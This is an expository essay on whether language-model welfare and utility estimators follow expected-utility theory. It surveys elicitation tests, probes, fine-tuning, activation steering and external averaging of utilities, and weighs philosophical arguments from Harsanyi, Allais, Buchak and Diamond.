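Asking a model for its probabilities helps only if those are the probabilities behind its choices. Yamin and colleagues proposed a test of this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). If a model's stated probability is its real belief, its choices should give no information about the truth beyond what that probability already gives.

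Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of kidney disease, but recommends a test for only 50 of them. If it had no other information about who has the disease, about 10 people in each half should have it. If 15 of the patients it selected have the disease and only 5 of the others do, the model is using information that its stated probabilities leave out.

The test is convenient for studying utility estimators because it works whatever the model's utilities are. However, it can only show that a stated probability is incomplete, not that it is complete. A model that chose patients at random would pass because its choices would carry no information about who is ill.

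*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) examined the connection more directly, using nine models and 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts, giving one numerical probability, two ratings on a five-step scale, and thirteen yes-or-no decisions.

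Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. For a threshold of 20%, the prompts were:

- Act if the probability of the event is above 20%.
- Decide whether to act, given that missing a real case is four times as costly as a false alarm.
- Decide whether to take a bet that gains four points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't.

A risk-neutral model should make the same decision in all three. If the probability of winning is p, the bet's expected value is 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 20%. The other sets used thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

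Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single hidden number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. They required the model's probability of acting to rise with this number. For new cases, they estimated the number from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. They scored the predictions with a concordance index, which measures how often predictions rank cases correctly (0.5 is chance). The index was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one didn't detectably improve the predictions.

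The numerical probability summarized the hidden number well. For the best models, it achieved more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This is encouraging for the election test because it suggests that asking a capable model for its probabilities would give roughly the ones it acts on. However, the study cites Pal and colleagues (2025), who found that models' stated confidence didn't match their actions, so the result may not hold for every kind of task.

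A model's decisions can be predictable and still be wrong for the stated payoffs. Suppose a model takes a bet that gains four points or loses one only when the probability of winning is at least 60%. That threshold predicts its choices perfectly, but the threshold that maximizes expected points is 20%. A researcher who assumed expected utility would infer that the model weights a one-point loss as heavily as a six-point gain, since 0.6 × 4 = 0.4 × 6.

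Smolin and Wilder found mismatches of this kind. Among three models they examined closely, GPT-5.6 Terra kept closer to the instructed thresholds than Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B did. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was described as a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could justify this. As with other kinds of framing, though, the same belief leads to different fitted utilities depending on how the researcher presents the choice.

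The probabilities also change as a model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The elicited utilities in the election test came from one-letter answers given without reasoning, so they might not reflect the probability the model reaches after reasoning.

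The researchers supplied payoffs or instructions for every decision in this study except one plain decision in each area, so the models needed their own beliefs but mostly not their own utilities. An implicit lottery requires both. A model could use its probabilities correctly when the prompt gives the payoffs but fail to do so when it compares a Democratic win to a kayak.

### What the variance of a fitted utility measures

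The variance in a Thurstonian fit describes scatter in the model's choices, which can differ greatly from how risky the option is.

A guaranteed outcome can have a large utility variance if it is hard to compare with others. Suppose saving a painting from a fire has a mean utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and a free lunch has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0. The model picks the painting only 69% of the time, even though both outcomes are guaranteed.

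A gamble can have almost no fitted variance even when its outcomes vary widely. A model that calculates expected values will always prefer a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing to a sure $49, and always prefer a sure $51 to the coin flip. Because these choices are consistent, the fitted variance will be tiny. A strongly risk-averse model would value the coin flip less, but that would lower the fitted mean rather than raise the variance.

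The variances are also hard to estimate. Mazeika and colleagues fitted 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, to 8,965 pairs with 20 answers each, so each outcome appeared in about 36 pairs. As a baseline, they simulated a model that answered at random. The option it chose more often in each pair received 58.7% of the answers on average, because 20 random answers rarely split exactly in half. Small differences between fitted variances may just reflect this kind of sampling error.

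The variance could reflect risk in the special case where a model bases each answer on a single possible result, such as a successful operation in some answers and a failed one in others. Its choices would then vary more when the possible results were further apart. To test this, researchers could compare coin flips with the same average, such as one that pays $60 or $40 and one that pays $100 or $0, and check whether the variance rises with the gap between the prizes. They would also have to rule out that the variance rises because the wider gamble is harder to compare with other options.

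### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell developed *distributional preference learning* to reveal disagreement that ordinary reward models average away. Their estimator outputs a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single number. If half the labellers would score the operation at 80 and half at 20, an ordinary estimator might output 50, while a distributional one can show that the labellers disagree widely.

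The spread is mainly evidence of disagreement among labellers, but comparisons alone can't establish its cause. Suppose people choose "I agreed to the operation" over "I put off the operation" half the time. They may have opposite values, or each may be torn between the two options. They may also have the same values but imagine different operations, in which case the apparent disagreement comes from unstated uncertainty about outcomes.

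Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the question and by adding detail to it. If the same people choose differently when they see the pair again, part of the split is noise in individual choices. If the split disappears once the text states what the operation was for and how it turned out, people were assuming different outcomes. Any split that remains after both checks is better evidence of a difference in values.

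Measuring uncertainty in the estimator's score itself requires a different method. A common one in machine learning is to train several copies of the estimator with different random seeds or different samples of the data and compare their scores. If the copies score a rare procedure at 20, 50 and 80, the training data do not determine its value. Close agreement is less informative, because copies trained on the same labels can make the same mistake.

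The table describes three imaginary operations, each with an average score of 50. It shows why none of these spreads can be used in place of another.

| Operation | Utility of the result | Labellers' scores | Scores from retrained copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, with even odds | 10 or 90 | All close to 50 | 49 to 51 |
| Well-known, with a certain but controversial result | The same for every patient | Half 20, half 80 | 49 to 51 |
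| Rare, with a certain result | The same for every patient | None available | 20 to 80 |

The distinction matters if developers use a spread to make an estimator cautious, for example by judging each option by the low end of its spread. This rule gives the controversial operation 20 and the one with even odds 50 when applied to the labellers' scores, so it favours a gamble on the patient's health over a certain result that some people dislike. The rule may be a reasonable way to protect a minority of labellers, but it does not protect against bad outcomes.

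### Looking for uncertainty inside the network

A network might represent more about an option than its output shows. Researchers can look for this extra information with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. They choose the weights so that the sum predicts a quantity such as the utility of an outcome.

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) is an early study in this area that needed very little training on human judgments. The researchers computed embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, for the scenarios in the ETHICS utilitarianism task. They then found the single direction along which these embeddings varied most. They used the human labels only to decide which end of that direction was more pleasant and to set a cut-off.

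With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, this one direction identified the more pleasant scenario 73.9% of the time. BERT-large, an older model that Hendrycks and colleagues had tuned on the full training set, was 74.6% accurate. With 300 directions and a trained classifier, the best accuracy rose to 81.84%, about the same as that of the best tuned model in the original ETHICS study.

Part of this success comes from the data. The crowdworkers wrote the scenarios in order to rank them by pleasantness, so pleasantness unsurprisingly explains much of the variation among them. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of dataset is a form of supervision. The dataset also leaves out scenarios on which labellers substantially disagreed, so high accuracy can't show whether an embedding represents disagreement. The test only requires choosing the better scenario in each pair, so an embedding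 could pass by associating words like "sour" with unpleasantness, without representing any probabilities.

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the Thurstonian mean and variance of each outcome from a model's activations. They then measured how well the predicted utilities accounted for the model's choices. Accuracy was close to chance for Llama 3.2 (1B). For larger models, it approached the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the choices, and deeper layers gave better predictions. They concluded that larger models represent utilities internally.

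The reported result is the best across layers, and choosing a layer by its test accuracy makes a probe look slightly better than it is. But this would hardly explain such a large improvement with model size. A more important limitation is that a probe can find information that the model never uses when it chooses. The evidence would be stronger if changing the activations along the probe's direction changed the model's preferences accordingly.

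The probe for variance doesn't identify uncertainty about outcomes either, because its training target is the scatter in the model's choices. A successful probe for the mean also doesn't show that a network represents probability separately from value. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, then a 20% chance of an outcome worth 100, a 40% chance of one worth 50 and a sure outcome worth 20 all have an expected utility of 20. A probe that read 20 for all three would be consistent with correct averaging, but it couldn't distinguish the 20% chance from the sure outcome.

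Researchers could look for separate representations of probability and prize by varying the two independently, for instance by combining a 10% or a 90% chance with either mild pain relief or a complete cure. One probe should track the probability and another the prize, each unaffected by changes in the other. The researchers would also need to check both probes on unfamiliar wordings and on implicit lotteries, since a probe that only detects the characters "90%" would pass the simpler test.

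## Can expected-utility consistency be trained or built in?

Developers can train a language model to choose between investments as a particular utility function requires, and the training carries over to investments the model hasn't seen. They can also use ordinary code outside the model to average the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, which guarantees the expected-utility property. Neither approach guarantees that the utilities are right, and the published tests mostly check how a system chooses between uncertain options.

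Training can make a lottery's utility equal the expected utility of its outcomes, U(L) = E[U(o)], by changing the lottery's score or the outcomes' scores. Suppose an estimator scores full recovery at 100, no improvement at 0 and a coin flip between them at 40. Training could raise the score for the coin flip to 50 or lower the score for full recovery to 80. Either change removes the inconsistency, but lowering the score for full recovery may make a correct score wrong.

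### Training towards a chosen utility function

Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) on their investment task. They again used the formula V = μ − βR, in which a higher β means more risk aversion. The model started with a β of 0.0091. They trained one copy towards 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, and another towards 0.0045.

For each pair of investments, they calculated the difference in V under the target β and multiplied it by a constant that sets how decisively the model should choose. They then trained the model to bring the gap between its logits for "A" and "B" towards that number. Suppose A has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 40%, and B has 8% and 10%. With a β of 0.0001, V is 3.8 higher for A, so with a constant of 1 the model should choose A about 98% of the time. With a β of 0.0045, V is 3.1 higher for B.

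The training also penalized position effects, cycles and sensitivity to a plainly worse third option. The table shows the results on menus held out of training. The second row converts each β into the sure return that is equivalent, under the formula, to an investment with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%.

| | Before fine-tuning | Target 0.0001 | Target 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
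| Measured β | 0.0091 | 0.000087 | 0.00456 |
| Equivalent sure return | 0.9% | 9.9% | 5.6% |
| Variation in logit gaps explained | 89% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. This is inconsistent with their own standard errors, which place each measured value more than three standard errors from its target. The misses hardly matter in practice, since they change the equivalent sure return by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

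The drop to 0.800 on irrelevant alternatives is also less serious than it looks, because the score depends on how strongly a model's logits respond to the investments, and they barely responded before fine-tuning. In terms of expected return, the worse third option shifted the original model's preferences by roughly 4 percentage points and the fine-tuned model's by roughly 0.6. Within this task, fine-tuning made the distances between options much more reliable.

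It is less clear what the model learned. Every menu gave a mean and a standard deviation, so the model may have learned a rule for combining two printed numbers. We could find out by offering the copy with a β of 0.0045 three options in a new form:

- a sure return of 5.6%
- equal chances of gaining 40% and losing 20%
- a 90% chance of gaining 20% and a 10% chance of losing 80%

Both gambles have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. The target utility function gives all three options almost the same value, so a model that had learned to average that function over outcomes would be nearly indifferent between them. A model that had learned only the rule for means and standard deviations might prefer one of them.

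Buchanan and Foster also gave the original model the same menus in a more compact format, and its β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, almost as far as it fell after fine-tuning towards risk neutrality. Letting the model reason before answering lowered its β to 0.0050. They don't report either check for the fine-tuned copies, so we don't know whether the new preferences would hold if the wording changed.

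### Training on statements about risk

Other training aims to reproduce human attitudes to risk. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) gave two small open models descriptions of 400 invented people. When asked directly, Llama 3 (8B) classified 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men as risk averse. But when it chose between gambles and sure amounts on their behalf, the utility curves fitted to its choices were almost identical for men and women.

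The researchers used direct preference optimization to bring the choices into line with the descriptions. This method trains a model to make one response more likely relative to another. If the model had classified someone as risk seeking, the preferred response might describe the thrill of betting, and the other might favour lower risks. The researchers report better alignment with each person's risk preference, especially in complex decisions.

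This method doesn't specifically train a model to average utilities correctly. The example statements contain no probabilities or amounts, so a model could become more cautious by flattening its utility function, underweighting probabilities or adding a bonus to sure outcomes. Only the first is compatible with expected utility. The labels also come from the model's guesses about people, so training may strengthen stereotypes about women and men. A common-ratio test for each invented person would show whether the model had become consistently cautious or just favored sure outcomes more.

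Correcting for raters' distorted probabilities, as in the simulation with robots and pedestrians, is more promising for the utilities themselves because it is meant to keep the distortion out of the utility scale.

### Steering the activations

Researchers can also change a model's choices without retraining it, by adding a *steering vector* to its internal activations as it runs. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) did this with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations*. To map the model's preferences, they showed it two gambles over $0, $50 and $100, kept the one it chose, replaced the other with a random new gamble, and repeated this for 3,000 choices. This works because gambles that the model tends to choose stay in the procedure longer.

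They then asked the model how appealing each gamble was, recorded its activations, and used regression to find the combination of activations that best predicted the map. They used the regression weights as the steering vector. Adding the vector made the model more willing to gamble, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. A vector built by contrasting words like "danger" with words like "safety" had little effect on these choices.

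Steering also changed the model's ratings of how risky 150 real activities were, from bungee jumping to cheating in an exam, and the text it wrote about them. With the vector added, the model called stealing a cable connection a relatively minor offence. However, steering affected choices in the gambles most in late layers and ratings most in early ones, so the researchers didn't show that one adjustment in one place controls both. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, steering changed the ratings but had a negligible effect on the gambles, because the model already took the risky option every time.

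The choice test used only four gambles, each against a sure amount. The results could come from a changed utility function, but they could also come from a bonus or penalty for any uncertain option, which would make a consistent model inconsistent. Suppose a model values $3,000 at 78, $4,000 at 100 and nothing at 0. It prefers an 80% chance of $4,000, worth 80, to a sure $3,000. It also prefers a 20% chance of $4,000, worth 20, to a 25% chance of $3,000, worth 19.5. A penalty of 5 for any uncertain option would reverse the first preference but not the second, because both options in the second choice are uncertain.

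If steering subtracts 5 points from every uncertain option, the sure $3,000 beats the 80% chance by 78 to 75, while the 20% chance still beats the 25% chance by 15 to 14.5. No utility function fits both choices, so steering has created a certainty effect. A flatter utility function would have reversed both preferences or neither. Running common-ratio pairs at several steering strengths would distinguish a penalty on uncertainty from a flatter utility function.

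Zhu and colleagues could also redraw the preference map while steering the model. The original map didn't fit expected utility, so making the model bolder or more cautious wouldn't be enough to make its preferences consistent.

### Doing the multiplication outside the model

The most direct remedy is to ask for each possible outcome and its probability, have the model score each outcome separately, and use ordinary code to calculate the probability-weighted average. The expected-utility property then holds by construction. Putting probabilities into a standard sentence removes differences in wording but still leaves the averaging to the model.

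Suppose a system gives a treatment a 70% chance of full recovery, scored at 100, and a 30% chance of no improvement, scored at 0. The system values the treatment at its expected utility, 70, so it recommends the treatment over a certain partial recovery, which it scores at 60. The table shows how each input could be wrong.

| Error in the system's inputs | True value of treatment | True value of partial recovery | Better option |
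|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 60 | Treatment |
| Partial recovery is really worth 75 | 70 | 75 | Partial recovery |
| The chance of full recovery is really 55% | 55 | 60 | Partial recovery |
| The list omits a 5% chance of death, worth −400 | 50 | 60 | Partial recovery |

In the last row, the other 25% is still no improvement. The system would calculate 70 for the treatment every time, and a test of U(L) = E[U(o)] would find no error.

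*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind for language models. The model names the unknown factors that affect a decision, lists a few possible values for each, and rates how likely each value is, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Code turns the ratings into probabilities and uses them to sample circumstances. The model then ranks pairs of actions and sampled circumstances by how well they serve the user's goal, and code fits a Bradley–Terry scale to the rankings. Each action's score is its average on this scale over its samples.

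In one test, DeLLMa chose which of several fruits would earn a farmer the most in the following year. With 64 samples per action, it was right in 73.3% of 120 problems, while OpenAI's o1-preview, asked directly, was right in 33.3%. Newer models more often calculate expected value themselves, so DeLLMa's advantage may be smaller now.

The 120 problems are also less varied than they might seem, because they are all the menus of two or more fruits from the same seven, and one year's prices and yields determine every answer. Guessing at random would get about 30% right. A system that knew only which fruit would earn the most, and guessed whenever that fruit wasn't on the menu, would get about 69% right. DeLLMa's score is therefore not strong evidence that it handles uncertainty well.

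In a smaller version of the fruit test, replacing GPT-4's own forecasts with equal probabilities for every value lowered its accuracy only from 60.0% to 58.3%, a difference of two problems. The same change lowered Claude 3's accuracy from 40.8% to 32.5%. Accurate choices can therefore depend mainly on the scores for actions rather than on the forecasts.

DeLLMa's scale also has the weakness of any scale built only from rankings of definite outcomes. The researchers agreed with GPT-4's preferences 70.4% of the time and with one another's 77.5% of the time. This comparison tests the order of outcomes but not the distances between them, which the average depends on. For a farmer who wants to maximise expected revenue, the code could average dollar amounts instead, but a medical decision has no such ready-made scale.

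Lotteries would provide the missing distances, but using them brings back the judgments that the system was supposed to avoid. Matched coin flips, like the ones used to find the utility of $130, would at least limit the effect of distorted probabilities.

### Building in exceptions

Separating probability from value also lets designers depart from expected utility on purpose. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) built a system on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure of imagining each possible outcome and asking whether the choice would still seem justified. The system does no learning, because people supply the outcomes, probabilities and utilities.

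In their example, a library system can use other students' borrowing records to recommend a useful book to someone with an exam the next day. Recommending it raises the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, but there is a 5% chance that the other students find out that the system used their data. If passing is worth 1 and being found out is worth −5, recommending has an expected utility of 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29 and not recommending has 0.30, so the system doesn't recommend the book. If the chance of discovery were 4%, recommending would be worth 0.34 and the system would recommend it, so even a small error in a probability can change the decision.

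When all the utilities belong to one class, this procedure picks the action with the higher expected utility. But designers can put some outcomes in a higher class, so that even a tiny chance of one outweighs any benefit in a lower class. This violates continuity, because no improvement in the student's chance of passing could compensate for a slightly higher chance of discovery. Designers can also forbid an outcome altogether. When Kolker and colleagues forbade the misuse of data, the system did not recommend the book, even though the student's result was the only utility.

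### Checking the utilities as well as the choices

The costs of the three methods differ in kind. The figures come from separate experiments, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | Preparation | Extra work per decision | Needs access to the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on investments | 0.9 or 2.5 hours of training | None | Yes |
| Steering | About 2 hours on one A100 processor to compute the vectors | Adding a vector | Yes |
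| DeLLMa | Writing prompts and code | Many queries, costing $0.09 to $0.37 in total | No |

To test whether training or steering repairs a model's utilities, researchers should elicit its utilities before and after the change, both for plain outcomes and for lotteries over outcomes that the training never used, such as a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a kayak. If each lottery's utility moves to its expected utility and the utilities of the plain outcomes stay the same, the repair extends beyond the training task. If only money gambles improve, the model has probably just learned how to answer that kind of question.

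Calculating expected utility outside the model doesn't change the model, so its direct answers may still be inconsistent. The scores it supplies can be inconsistent too, because many outcomes on the list are implicit lotteries. "Partial recovery", for instance, might mean walking unaided or walking with a stick.

Suppose the model scores partial recovery at 60, walking unaided at 95 and walking with a stick at 55, and assigns equal probabilities to the last two after a partial recovery. The score of 60 is below the treatment's 70, but averaging the two more detailed outcomes gives 75, which reverses the recommendation. Checking the final multiplication can't detect this inconsistency, but repeating the calculation at several levels of detail would reveal it.

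## Is it a mistake for a welfare estimator to depart from expected utility?

Code can compute expected utility exactly, but that doesn't settle whether a welfare estimator should value gambles that way. Philosophers disagree, mostly about how much weight bad outcomes deserve beyond their probability. Almost nobody defends a valuation that changes when the same gamble is described in different words.

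### The case for independence

The argument for independence starts from the fact that only one outcome of a lottery will happen. In each of Allais's two pairs of options, your choice makes no difference if one of tickets 12–100 is drawn. If one of tickets 1–11 is drawn, the two pairs offer the same choice. Someone who knew which group the winning ticket belonged to would have no reason to choose differently in the two pairs, and it is hard to see how not knowing could give them one.

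The value of the prize for ticket 5 shouldn't depend on the prize for ticket 50, because nobody can collect both in the same draw. Goods that people enjoy together can affect each other's value, as when butter is worth more to someone who has bread.

### Long runs and sure losses

A more practical argument is that maximising expected utility gives better results over many decisions. Suppose a cautious estimator scores an even chance of 100 points at 25. A hospital uses it for 10,000 patients, and each can have either that gamble or a sure 30 points. The sure 30 scores higher, so the hospital would choose it every time. If patients' results are independent, taking the gamble every time has about a 95% chance of giving an average between 49 and 51.

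The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three limits to this argument. People make some decisions, such as choosing a career, only a few times. Results may not be independent, since a failed course of antibiotics makes the next course more likely to fail. And even a highly probable good average is not guaranteed. The first limit largely doesn't apply to an estimator that scores thousands of cases. But the high average is the hospital's, and the roughly 5,000 patients who get nothing don't benefit from the others' luck.

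Sure-loss arguments apply to a single person. Suppose someone has common-ratio preferences, so that she prefers a sure £3,000 to an 80% chance of £4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. She holds the 25% chance of £3,000.

1. She pays a dealer 1 pound to swap it for the 20% chance of 4,000. The dealer runs this lottery in two stages, with a 25% chance of reaching the second stage and then an 80% chance of winning.
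2. If she reaches the second stage, she pays another pound to swap the 80% chance for a sure 3,000.

She ends up with the 25% chance of 3,000 that she started with, less 1 or 2 pounds.

She can avoid this loss by foreseeing the second swap and refusing the first, but she then keeps the lottery she likes less. She would also turn down free information, because it would lead her to choose what she beforehand considers the worse plan. If she must choose before the first stage, she commits to the 80% chance of 4,000, but if she first learns that she has reached the second stage, she takes the sure 3,000.

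Her other option is to make a plan and stick to it, even when she no longer likes the next step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that agents who depart from expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or base their choices on something other than consequences. Sticking to a plan may be easier for software than for people, but an estimator that scores each step afresh has no plan.

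### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, connected expected utility for individuals with what is good for a group. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state his theorem with three premises:

- **Individuals.** The ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
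- **Society.** The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
- **Ex ante Pareto.** A prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone.

From these premises it follows that a lottery's overall value is a weighted sum of expected individual utilities, with a positive weight a for each person:

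U(L) = a₁E[u₁(o)] + a₂E[u₂(o)] + … + aₙE[uₙ(o)]

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the addition with an example. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and neither likes coconuts. Under one coin toss, heads gives both their favourite fruit and tails gives both a coconut. Under another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has a 50% chance of getting their favourite fruit under both tosses, so by ex ante Pareto the two tosses are equally good overall.

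Let V be overall utility, with V = 0 when both get coconuts. Since society also follows expected utility, 0.5 × V(both) = 0.5 × V(only Ann) + 0.5 × V(only Bob), so V(both) = V(only Ann) + V(only Bob). By ex ante Pareto, overall utility follows Ann's utility when Bob's fruit stays the same, and follows Bob's when Ann's fruit stays the same. If we also assume that it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being, the weights are equal.

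The utilities in this theorem are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Suppose an estimator scores each patient's outcome at w, but the patient's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of w. A sure 36 has a utility of 6, and an even chance of 100 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the sure outcome is better for every patient. An estimator that averages its own scores values the gamble at 50 and recommends it to everyone, which violates ex ante Pareto. A scale fitted to choices between sure outcomes could go wrong in the same way.

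Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism, because von Neumann–Morgenstern utility may not be proportional to well-being. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't refer to one precise quantity, so nothing determined when one gain was twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi was free to define the relative size of gains using preferences over lotteries.

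Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, even if Sen is right, the theorem ties attitudes to risk to attitudes to inequality. Suppose everyone's utility is the same function of well-being. If that function is linear, a sure 5 units of well-being is as good for a person as an even chance of 10 or 0, and two people with 5 each are as well off in total as one with 10 and one with 0. If it is a square root, the sure 5 is better than the gamble, and the equal division is better than the unequal one. An estimator that is cautious about risks to each person's well-being but simply adds up well-being across people therefore violates one of the theorem's premises.

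If a utilitarian estimator uses expected utility and its utility is linear in lives saved, it ranks options by the expected number of lives saved. It must therefore assign the same value to a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people as to saving 500 for certain. Designers who want it to prefer saving the 500 have to give up either linear utility or expected utility.

The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain that it doesn't extend well to people with different beliefs. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that it will rain and Bob is 90% sure that it won't. They consider a bet that adds 10 to the winner's utility and takes 20 from the loser's. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so both prefer to bet, yet their total utility is certain to fall by 10. If an estimator supplies its own probabilities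 for an implicit lottery, its scores can conflict in the same way with the preferences of the people whose welfare it scores.

### Caring more about the worst outcomes

Allais thought his choices were reasonable because sensible people care about both the average utility of a gamble's results and how widely those results vary. He proposed adding to expected utility a term for riskiness based on the gamble's standard deviation and skewness, or lopsidedness.

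The main reply is that the choices fit expected utility once we describe the outcomes fully. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million may be worse than simply winning nothing, because it brings regret. But if we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, we can make any choice fit expected utility. John Broome therefore counts two outcomes as different only if the difference justifies preferring one to the other. We can apply this test to a welfare estimator. If a patient would regret a failed gamble for years, the regret lowers their welfare, so the outcome's score should include it. A patient who never learns there was a safe option can't regret missing it, so a bonus for certainty needs some other justification in that case.

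Lara Buchak offers one. Consider two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for sure to a coin flip between two cups and none. One can't stomach a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be certain of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory has to explain both choices by a second cup that adds less utility. Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* separates them by adding a risk function r to the utilities and probabilities. With the outcomes in order from worst to best, so that u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, a gamble's value is:

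u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here pᵢ is the probability of doing at least as well as outcome i. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of 0 or 100 is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25, the same value that the cautious estimator in the hospital assigns.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes three bets with the same expected utility. The amounts in the table are utilities, and the last column is calculated with Buchak's formula.

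| Bet | Expected utility | Value with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip: win 10 or lose 1 | 4.5 | 1.75 |
| Coin flip: win 1,000,010 or lose 1,000,001 | 4.5 | −499,998.25 |
| One-in-a-million chance to win 5,499,999, otherwise lose 1 | 4.5 | −1.00 |

The same function is consistent with Allais's choices. Suppose that winning nothing has a value of 0, winning $1 million has a value of 1, and winning $5 million has a value of 2. The sure million is then worth 1, which is more than the alternative gamble's 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901. In the other pair, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.02, which is more than the 0.0121 for the 11% chance of $1 million.

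An agent that squares every probability, so that r(p) = p², passes the halving test and can't produce the common-ratio reversal, but an agent with r(p) = (p + p²)/2 can. If its utility is proportional to money, the second agent values an 80% chance of 4,000 at 2,880, so it prefers a sure 3,000. It values a 20% chance of 4,000 at 480 and a 25% chance of 3,000 at about 469, so here it prefers the chance of 4,000. If Buchak is right, a certainty effect of this size is therefore rational.

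Defenders of expected utility reply that people who depart from it can be led into sure losses and may refuse free information, and these objections apply to Buchak's theory as much as to Allais's. Buchak's defenders can answer that expected utility has its own problem, because curved utility is a poor explanation of caution about small bets. Matthew Rabin proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse a coin flip to lose $100 or gain $110, at every level of wealth, must also refuse a coin flip to lose $1,000 or gain any amount, however large.

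An estimator's choice can depend on whether it scores patients individually or as a group. With r(p) = p², it rejects the even chance of 100 for each of the 10,000 hospital patients when it scores them one at a time. If it applies the same formula to their average result, the gamble is worth about 49.7, well above 30. However, scoring the whole group can conflict with ex ante Pareto. A coin toss that gives Ann and Bob either 100 each or 0 each has a total worth 50, while a toss that gives 100 to exactly one of them has a total worth 100, even though each person's chances are the same in both.

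### A fair chance

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, accepted expected utility for individuals but objected to Harsanyi's use of it for society. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug, and Ann and Bob need it equally, so giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob. If society follows expected utility, tossing a coin to decide is no better than handing the dose to Ann. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

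The usual reply is again to describe the outcomes more fully. "Ann gets the dose after a fair toss" differs from "Ann gets the dose because the doctor picked her", and expected utility permits different utilities for the two. Without this distinction, Diamond's preference seems to have the awkward implication that the doctor should toss again after the coin has picked Ann, since the choice is once more between giving her the dose and tossing a coin.

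An estimator whose only inputs are Ann's and Bob's health can't account for any of this. For its estimates to reflect fairness, its input must also describe how the doctor allocated the dose, and it must be trained to give fairness weight.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

If utility has no upper limit, expected utility lets very unlikely outcomes dominate decisions. An estimator that is linear in lives values a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10 trillion future people at 10,000 lives, so it would choose that chance over saving 9,000 people for certain. The problem is worse in the St. Petersburg game with prizes in utility rather than money, where any chance of playing, however small, beats every finite prize.

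One remedy, which goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli in the eighteenth century, is to treat very small probabilities as zero. But small risks add up. If the cut-off is one in a million, an estimator that assesses people one at a time will ignore a factory that exposes 10 million people to a one-in-two-million chance of death each, though about five will die.

Another remedy is to cap utility, which rules out infinite expected utilities. But a capped utility function can't be linear in lives. Close to the cap, saving another million people adds almost no utility. The ETHICS model that scored saving a million lives barely above saving 10,000 already behaves this way, although nobody chose its cap for a moral reason.

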